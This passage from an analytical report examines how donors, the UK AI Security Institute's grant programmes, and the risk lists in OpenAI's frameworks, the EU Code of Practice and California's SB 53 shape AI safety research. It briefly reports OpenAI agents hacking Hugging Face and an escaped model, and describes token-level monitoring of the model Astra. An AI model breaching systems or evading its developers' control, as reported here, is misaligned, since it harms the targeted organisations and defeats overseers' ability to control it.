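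Coefficient has responded by waiting less for applications. It closed one call for proposals to free up staff, who now identify a gap, recruit someone to fill it and help that person start an organisation. According to the recruiting post, even when applications come in, investigators often do some "creative steering and reshaping".

This is intervention evidence, because the funder describes steering the work. It shows that Coefficient shapes the research agenda, but not that it does so for Anthropic's benefit. Coefficient wants to start a credible scorecard of AI companies, on which Anthropic might do badly. It also wants more outside auditors, but that is weaker evidence of independence because Anthropic has called for outside review too.

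### Dependence or conviction

Some critics believe that donors with money in AI will only support work that AI companies can accept. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". According to the same article, Anthropic's employees are likely to favour groups that test models, do alignment research or propose pragmatic rules, and to give little to PauseAI or MIRI. The article also quotes a prediction from an online forum that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

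Elmore's accusation is difficult to test. A funder might reject PauseAI because PauseAI threatens Anthropic, or because the funder thinks protests are ineffective. Good Ventures turns down other groups for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's profits. Coefficient Giving says some conservative organisations working on AI policy may not suit it. One point against the accusation is that Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which printed the accusation and discussed Coefficient's outsized influence at length.

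The donors say their convictions came before the money. Open Philanthropy was making AI grants in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, and Berger recalls that people found the subject "really weird". Moskovitz and Tuna say they invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", according to a New York Times article that Jacobine (2026) partly reposted. In early 2025, they moved their stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally. On the day of the listing, the newspaper published their statement that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, which investors trying to push up the share price would not have said that day.

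The dependence that worries Stan remains after the transfer. If the nonprofit funds safety research with its shares, its budget will still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot easily tell which grants depend on the shares.

Friendship and common beliefs may matter more than owning shares. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, once shared a home with Dario Amodei, later married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025) and Transformer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. People this close can agree about which dangers matter even if none of them is protecting an investment. However, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports an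 acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

Effective altruists also have a principled reason to pass over some systemic problems, because they look for causes that are important, tractable and neglected. When Smith raised the criticism that Coefficient was not investing in American democracy, Berger replied that it does spend money on the country's problems, but that these are less neglected than others. A donor who reasons this way could leave job loss to economists and governments without thinking about AI companies at all. The donor would still need to check whether economists are studying the effects of very advanced AI.

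### What conflict-of-interest rules cover

Most of the known rules concern whose money an organisation may take. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, takes money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have no published conflict-of-interest policies on donations from AI companies' employees.

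Daniela Amodei sits on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Two people who lead organisations that GiveWell deals with help to choose some of Anthropic's directors. According to GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, a rule keeps Amodei out of the board's decisions about those two people or their organisations. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of this kind in 2017.

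Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that outside bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that owns no shares in the company could still depend on donations from people who do. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

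These rules are all meant to protect a particular judgement, such as whether a model is safe or which charity gets a grant. They do little about agenda capture, because none of them stops a foundation that holds shares in an AI company from deciding which problems researchers will study. As METR describes its policy, it rules out a gift from an Anthropic executive but not necessarily one from a foundation that holds Anthropic shares, although METR says it has usually been stricter in practice. It would help more if foundations published their holdings in AI companies and the subjects of the proposals they accept and reject, because outsiders could then check whether the holdings are associated with the funding decisions.

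### Donors and government

Other critics, many of them in the AI industry, think safety donors have too much influence over government. Kevin Bass made an extreme version of this case on social media in September 2026, calling Anthropic and its allies a "regulatory capture machine" (Bass, 2026). In his account, Moskovitz's Anthropic shares pay for METR and for journalists who warn about AI. The warnings create demand for regulation, which gives evaluators such as METR more power, and as Anthropic grows, there is more money for all of it.

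Bass claims that the shares belong to Good Ventures and that their value rose from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. Moskovitz's spokesman has not confirmed who holds them. Bass also says that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but METR's donation policy contradicts this. Bass treats any warning about AI as a product of this funding, which makes the argument almost impossible to refute.

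It has some basis in fact. Coefficient Giving funds think tanks that advise on AI policy and courses whose graduates work at the United Nations and the UK AI Security Institute. Berger told Smith that experts trained with philanthropic money could later "get hired by the regulators". Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and by March 2026 the company's employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four such politicians, according to Transformer.

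This is evidence of political influence but not of regulatory capture, because Bass does not identify any rule that favours the industry. Elmore and Bass also accuse the same donors of opposite things. Elmore thinks they protect Anthropic by withholding money from the groups that would stop it, while Bass thinks they enrich it by spreading alarm. Both could be right if the donors wanted rules that Anthropic could easily meet and its rivals could not, much as Ford may have hoped to burden smaller car makers in 1984. Testing this would require comparing what the rules that donor-funded groups support would cost each company.

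Even if donors were sincere and owned no shares, a few unelected people would still be choosing which dangers governments hear most about, which would raise a question about democracy. The magazine Asterisk put this question to the political theorist Rob Reich at a public discussion in July, which it introduced in *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger replied to Smith that philanthropy should support causes that neither voters nor markets will back but that have strong ethical arguments behind them. Berger also thinks donors have to build expertise in AI safety before governments are ready to regulate, because government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

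## The UK AI Security Institute: a public funder with a systemic and a technical programme

A government can pay for research that companies and donors neglect, as Britain did in October 2024 when its AI Safety Institute offered grants for research on systemic problems. By July 2025 the institute had become the AI Security Institute and had launched a much larger fund for technical research, whose backers included AI companies.

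Ministers created the institute in November 2023 without legislation, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critique of AI governance. Much of its work is testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Grants for systemic research

At first the institute focused on AI models themselves. In a 2024 notice about its new grants, the AI Safety Institute acknowledged that the danger to people and society also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which the models operate. At a summit in Seoul that May, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the grants. DIGIT reported that Shahar Avin, a safety researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, would help lead the programme.

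A new government took office in July and kept the programme. It committed £4 million to a first phase of about 20 projects, each receiving up to £200,000, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The total was to reach £8.5 million as the scheme progressed.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, defined systemic AI safety as "the attempt to safeguard societies and key infrastructure within them" from the risks of deploying AI. The institute contrasted this with technical work on models, which it called model safety. For misinformation, for example, it would consider funding research on how to help people trust genuine news when AI output is unreliable, but not research on training a model to make fewer false statements.

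This definition emphasises helping society to withstand AI more than changing who controls it. Even so, some of the topics that the institute suggested could have been awkward for AI companies. Three from the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* show the range:

- How does the structure of the market affect the systemic risks of advanced AI?
- How could employers be encouraged to use AI alongside workers instead of replacing them, so that workers on high and low incomes become more valuable?
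- How could researchers simulate the failure of AI tools in finance, and monitor markets for problems in real time?

These were suggestions to applicants, not funded projects. The AI Security Institute announced on its *Grants* page that it had selected 20 projects and that they were under way, but it did not name them. We can learn little from the number alone about whether the programme studied subjects that companies might prefer to avoid. A project to protect power stations from AI-assisted hackers would also count as systemic, and AI companies would have little reason to object to it.

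The institute ran the competition with two public bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK. Outside reviewers assessed the applications, an expert panel ranked the best ones, and the institute made the final choice. No AI company was a partner, though researchers from industry could take part in projects.

One of the institute's main criteria for the success of the first phase was whether the projects identified promising directions for larger grants in a second phase. But its Grants page mentions no second phase. Twenty grants of up to £200,000 cost at most £4 million, so at least £4.5 million of the sum that Donelan announced is unaccounted for. The institute may have spent it on other research, or ministers may never have released it.

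### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, Donelan's successor, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI.

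Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the technology department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for instance through a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the AI Security Institute might go unaddressed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that the change gave people affected by AI fewer ways to contest decisions about it.

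The critics are right that the remit was once wider. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure from the original mandate, which had included social harms. Four months before the renaming, the institute had described systemic safety as a key area of its work. Hogarth may still be right about how most staff spent their time, because testing models for dangerous abilities was already central to the institute.

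However, bias and free speech are only some of the systemic problems, and Kyle did not say that the institute would stop studying jobs, finance or the structure of the AI market. The institute still does some systemic research itself, whatever happened to its grants. It has since piloted a study of how AI affects work, using a representative sample of the British workforce. Participants did test tasks based on a standard classification of occupations, and the researchers want to use such results to estimate effects on the whole economy.

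The new remit also allowed plenty of technical research on the dangers that companies worry about. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so alignment counted as a security subject.

### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Grants normally ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. In February 2026 new partners brought the total to £27 million, and the institute announced its first 60 awards, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101 of them.

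Every project had to address one of two problems set out in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. One was how to prevent AI systems from doing things that endanger our collective security, even if they try to. The other was how to design systems that do not try to do such things. The institute divided these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ranging from theoretical to experimental. It also suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

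The institute gave three projects as examples of its awards. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying incentives and "rules of the game" for AI systems in use. The last project is partly systemic because it deals with the institutions around a model as well as the model's behaviour.

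The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that proposals did not have to be technical. But they had to fit the fund's priorities, and a study of wages or market power probably would not have. In the same document, the institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants for systemic grants to apply to the Alignment Project, though some of them would have had to change their subject first.

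| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million for the first phase, £8.5 million planned | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 |
| Projects | 20, of up to £200,000 each | 60, normally of up to £1 million each |
| Topics | Effects of AI on work, finance, health, the media and other parts of society | Stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or from trying to |
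| Partners | Public research funders | Public bodies, charities, investors, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |

Public money therefore helped correct the imbalance by paying for 20 systemic projects in a field with few funders. But the institute's technical fund was nearly seven times as large as the first phase of its systemic fund, not far from the imbalance of almost nine to one among public funders of climate research.

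Under the original plans, the Alignment Project's £15 million would have been less than twice the £8.5 million for systemic research. The ratio grew because the systemic programme apparently stopped after one phase while outside partners added to the technical one.

The missing second phase doesn't prove that the institute had turned against systemic research, because the Alignment Project also stalled. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of the project for that summer. By August the institute was saying on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

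### What the companies gave and what say they had

At the launch, Amazon Web Services promised up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government also listed Anthropic as a partner but did not say what Anthropic was giving. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives a figure for OpenAI's pledge but not for Microsoft's.

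| Company | Contribution | Link to the advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits | None listed |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, according to Transformer; amount not stated | None listed |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board |
| Microsoft | Support of an unstated kind and amount | None listed |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | Sydney Levine, a research scientist there |

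The companies had an opportunity to influence which projects won. The AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Funders could do this after an independent panel had assessed the full proposals, and the final decisions took the reviews into account. The institute later said, a little more narrowly, that "certain funders" might use additional scoring methods, but it did not say which funders.

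We don't know whether any company used this opportunity. The institute has described the people who assessed the winning projects only as expert reviewers and a moderation board. To show that a company steered the fund, we would need the scores, or at least a list of proposals that the independent panel recommended and the funders rejected. The American car makers had much clearer control over public research money in their battery consortium.

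A partner could also earmark its money. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, announced that Canada's contribution of up to $1 million was for Canadian research. An AI company could presumably have limited the topics its money could fund in the same way, but the institute has published no such condition.

The influence of OpenAI and Microsoft does not easily explain the fund's focus on alignment. The institute published its funding priorities in July 2025 and closed applications in September, but the government did not announce the two companies' support until February 2026. They might have discussed the fund privately before then, but the simpler explanation is that they supported it because they liked its existing focus. Anthropic and Amazon were involved from the start, so the dates do not rule out their influence.

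The advisory board had a clearer role in setting the agenda. The AI Security Institute announced that its expert advisers would "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. The board had seven members, including Kolter, Levine, Bengio and Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. Advisers with ties to frontier companies were a minority. Judging by their listed positions, most members were computer scientists, and none was an economist, lawyer or political scientist. They would probably recommend technical research whoever employed them.

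Bengio's place on the board may also create a conflict of interest, because LawZero won a grant. The institute said it would consider conflicts throughout the assessment, and it has not listed the advisers as judges of individual proposals.

The two programmes had different publication terms. Recipients of systemic grants had to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public, and to release any software under an open-source licence. In the Alignment Project, the institute would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder. It linked these restrictions mainly to venture capital, which some partners offered to businesses in return for shares. A university researcher with an ordinary grant might therefore have faced no restrictions.

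Company money widened the gap between the two programmes but probably did not create it. Even if the £27 million includes Amazon's credits, the fund would still have had more than £16 million without them and OpenAI's pledge, about four times the first phase of the systemic grants. Anthropic and Microsoft may have supplied part of that remainder, but governments and charities also contributed to it.

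### Why alignment got more money

National security explains much of the change in priorities. Weeks after the renaming, the UK government launched a £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security research. The fund invited work on protecting critical systems from failure, which the systemic programme had also covered, but did not advertise research on teaching or wages. We would expect this if ministers wanted to keep the parts of systemic safety that resembled defence and had less interest in the rest.

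Ministers also wanted economic growth, but they used it to justify both programmes. When Kyle opened the systemic grants in 2024, he said his focus was on "speeding up the adoption of AI", which required public trust, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. Ministers said almost the same about alignment in 2025 and 2026. A wish for growth may explain why they presented safety research as a way to reassure customers, but not why they preferred technical research to systemic research.

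Politics abroad may also have influenced the renaming. Fortune (2025) discussed it alongside American politics and compared Kyle's emphasis on growth with calls to be less risk-averse about AI. Britain and the United States had both just declined to sign a statement on AI at a summit in Paris. A British minister who wanted to stay close to Washington had reason to talk about weapons and crime instead of bias. That motive would be diplomatic, although the change in emphasis would also have suited American AI companies.

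Companies could most plausibly influence the institute through its need for access to their models. In *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, Kyle said the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported doubts among researchers about how much voluntary coalitions can achieve while private companies largely control access to the most powerful systems. Because the institute depends on companies for access, it might avoid funding research that embarrasses them.

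On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The government wanted several things from the company at once, but the timing does not show that Anthropic asked for anything in return. No evidence has emerged that a company objected to the systemic grants. The institute already depended on companies for access when it invited proposals on market structure, so that dependence did not stop it from raising the subject.

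An even weaker connection is through Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when the institute was founded and later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. In its advice on the appointment, the UK government recorded no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. He had also left office before the systemic grants opened, so he could not have ended them.

Disciplinary habit probably played a part too. The institute's alignment researchers could write a detailed list of problems, spend weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and advise the winners afterwards. A staff of mostly technical specialists would find it harder to do this for a study of wages. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, also argued for alignment on merit, calling it "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The institute could fund fewer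 than one in thirteen applicants to the Alignment Project, so there was demand for the money. A comparison of what the two programmes achieved would be a better test of merit, but the institute has not published one.

The institute may also have left systemic problems to other parts of government. Kyle's department was already funding work on bias, and the government has since set up a programme on AI and the future of work. If the department and the programme pay for independent research, Britain's public spending on AI safety could be more balanced than the institute's grants are. Checking this would require adding up every department's spending by topic.

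## Which risks company frameworks and laws name

Governments can influence research without giving grants. If a law requires AI companies to test their models for a particular danger, someone has to develop the tests and pay for them. Companies set similar requirements for themselves in safety policies that name the dangers they will measure before releasing a model. The people who write these laws and policies therefore have some control over what safety researchers study.

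### OpenAI drops persuasion

In the original December 2023 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and the ability of models to act on their own. It graded each from "low" to "critical".

The company removed persuasion in April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. To be tracked, a risk must now meet five criteria:

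- Plausible: there is an identifiable way for AI to cause the harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to being able to cause it.
- Severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could do the same thing with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

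OpenAI left persuasion out of its main policy on severe risks, explaining that many of the problems with persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that the risk did not fit its criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would deal with persuasion in other ways, including limits on the use of its products for political campaigns and investigations of influence operations.

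Persuasion fits the criteria badly. A chatbot that slowly changed how millions of people vote could do great harm without causing countable deaths or damage. But OpenAI introduced the criteria in the same document that dropped persuasion, so we can't tell whether it applied them impartially or chose them to exclude persuasion.

OpenAI also stopped tracking risks from nuclear and radiological weapons, because much of the necessary research is classified. It had no obvious commercial reason to drop them. It moved them to a second list of "research categories", for which it promised to develop better tests. It did not put persuasion on that list, although it said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.

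Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He added that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended putting persuasion back, though this is a weak argument for doing so.

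OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face and its new model Astra turned out to be unusually good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes planned changes to monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion.

### The EU drops discrimination and keeps manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a large effect on the EU's market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. This definition has little to do with the distinction between systemic and technical problems. Help with making a biological weapon counts as a systemic risk, even though companies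 mostly address it by changing and testing models.

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. The Code's drafters changed its list of risks several times between November 2024 and July 2025.

The first draft of the AI Code of Practice listed six risks, according to the law firm DLA Piper: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* reports that the second draft put privacy and surveillance among "other risks" that companies had to consider when looking for additional systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was also on an optional list.

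The drafters said other laws dealt better with the optional risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) suggests they also read the Act's definition narrowly. Discrimination by AI is not specific to the most advanced models, since an employer can use a simple one to reject candidates unfairly.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which campaigns for digital rights, had good answers to both arguments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. Some of the AI Act's other rules apply to the company that builds a product on top of a model, and that company may be unable to correct a bias in the model itself. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against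 it. This suggests that some discrimination gets worse as models grow, but not that it is specific to the most advanced ones.

The final Code partly met these objections. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Companies therefore can't simply ignore discrimination, but they have stricter duties for the four specified risks.

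The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, treats specified risks differently from others. For each specified risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. For any other risk, such as discrimination, the company first decides whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. If it does, the company may use another standard where tiers don't suit the risk.

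Manipulation was on both the first and last versions of the Code's list of risks, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its policy three months before the final Code appeared. So the drafters did not simply copy the latest policy of the best-known company they were regulating.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, partly to comply with the Code. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but calls the company's approach "exploratory" and gives no tiers for that risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what people do with a model. But the Code doesn't let companies replace tiers with another standard for a specified risk, so this approach doesn't appear to comply. The published document is only a summary, and OpenAI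 may have given the EU's AI Office more detail.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

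- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 has much lower thresholds than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack that killed 100 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. But the law's definition is narrow. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations, the law would probably not count them, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and the chatbot would have done none of the things the law lists.

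The table compares the risks in the three texts, with two earlier versions to show what changed.

| Risk | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU first draft, 2024 | EU final Code, 2025 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Listed | Specified | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Listed | Specified | Named |
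| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Listed | Specified | Named if the model acts without meaningful oversight |
| Loss of control | Tracked as part of autonomy | Research categories | Listed | Specified | Named |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked as part of autonomy | Tracked | Listed | Not specified separately | Not named |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Dropped | Listed | Specified | Not named |
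| Large-scale discrimination | Not tracked | Not tracked | Listed | General duty only | Not named |
| Job loss, concentration of power | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not among the six | General duty at most | Not named |

The EU's four specified risks closely match the four that OpenAI chose in 2023. OpenAI's early list may have shaped how regulators thought about the subject, which would be an example of discursive power. Or OpenAI and the EU drafters may both have taken the list from the same safety researchers, who were discussing most of these dangers before either text existed.

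### How a listed risk attracts money

Listing a risk can lead a company to spend money on it, as OpenAI's handling of cyberattacks shows. In 2025 the company set a "critical" threshold for hacking. A model would reach it if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt development of any such model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

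A threshold like this is useless without tests, so the company needed people to design and run them. In August 2026, early results suggested that Astra might have reached the threshold. OpenAI ran further evaluations, and on 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

The early results had already led OpenAI to require monitoring, from 7 August, whenever Astra ran with access to tools. Small programs first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, and the system alerts staff if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI estimates that monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored activity by about 20%.

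Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls this "a fifth of the machine". That estimate is too high, because the company doesn't monitor everything it runs. Still, few research grants could pay for monitoring on this scale. The monitoring also creates demand for research on control and on interpretability, which can help the programs read a model's internal activity.

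OpenAI spent this money partly because of the list and partly in response to the Hugging Face breach. It had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and Constantin reports that this was because it had underestimated what the model could do. After such an embarrassing failure, the company might have spent much of the money even if it had never tracked cyberattacks. But the threshold gave OpenAI a reason to test Astra and a policy to follow when the results came in.

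The EU Code could create similar demand outside the companies. It calls for companies to use evaluations that are at least state of the art, which gives them a reason to follow and fund new research on testing. Its suggested methods include model organisms, the deliberately misaligned models that Delaney and colleagues had expected most companies to neglect. Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their best models. These evaluators need salaries, and donors such as Coefficient Giving already fund tests of models' hacking and biology abilities.

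OpenAI's second criterion, that a risk must be measurable, can make this process circular. Researchers develop tests for the dangers that companies track, and a company can track only dangers for which tests exist or can be built. Genetic engineering had a similar advantage over agroecology, because early funding produced the results that justified more funding. OpenAI's research categories are a sensible way out of the circle, since they commit the company to developing tests for risks it can't yet measure. Persuasion's absence from these categories is therefore more important than its removal from the main list. More than a year later, the company was still "in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation.

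### Evidence that companies influence the rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The table shows the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

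| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting here refers to influence over which issues policymakers discuss, rather than over what scientists study. Over half of the experts mentioned academic capture, which is closer to agenda capture.

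These numbers show what informed people worry about, not how often each kind of influence occurs or how well it works. Seventeen people who work on the same subject will have read many of the same articles and may know one another. An expert can also describe agenda-setting convincingly without having seen a company change a rule. The interviews are more useful as a guide to where investigators should look for documents.

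In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from research and media coverage. They then looked for these patterns in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to control the narrative, most often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evasion or disputed readings of laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright.

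This gives a better idea of what companies and their allies do in public, but the count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Journalists covering a negotiation over an AI law will quote its opponents, and several reports may cover the same remark. Under the categories, an argument also counts as a sign of capture whether or not it is true. Regulation does sometimes stifle innovation, and a politician may say so without a company's encouragement. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, said they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

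Neither study examined how the EU's list of risks changed, but companies had access to the drafting. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts in charge of the chapter on advanced models wrote that they had tried to find compromises between these groups.

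The companies' access to the drafting doesn't show that they got what they wanted, and their critics had some access too. The narrow reading of systemic risk, which counted against treating discrimination as one, also had a basis in the Act, which had defined the term before drafting of the Code began. Companies may have argued for that reading, or for the definition itself during the earlier negotiations. To find out, we would need to compare their comments on each draft with the changes that followed. If several companies asked for discrimination to become optional and the drafters then adopted their reasoning, that would be intervention evidence, unlike a list of participants.

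### Do companies want to be regulated?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extreme dangers to get rules that favour them. Strict safety rules could burden smaller rivals, as Ford may have hoped they would in 1984. Talk of dangerous power might also impress investors.

The suspicion grew in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that they spoke shortly before the midterm elections, while their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

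Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI mentioned its recent pause in training. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a statement, because OpenAI held back its largest planned training run and accepted research delays. But it came soon after the Hugging Face breach, when the company badly needed to look careful. Anthropic's calls for regulation also carried little immediate risk, since President Trump had dismissed the need for new AI rules.

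The EU Code's safety chapter does not fit well with the suspicion that safety rules benefit dominant companies, because the cost of complying falls mainly on those companies. The experts who wrote the chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and urged the Commission to keep the group that small. They also wanted simpler procedures for small companies. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no duties under the chapter. The cost might still discourage a new competitor from trying to join the group.

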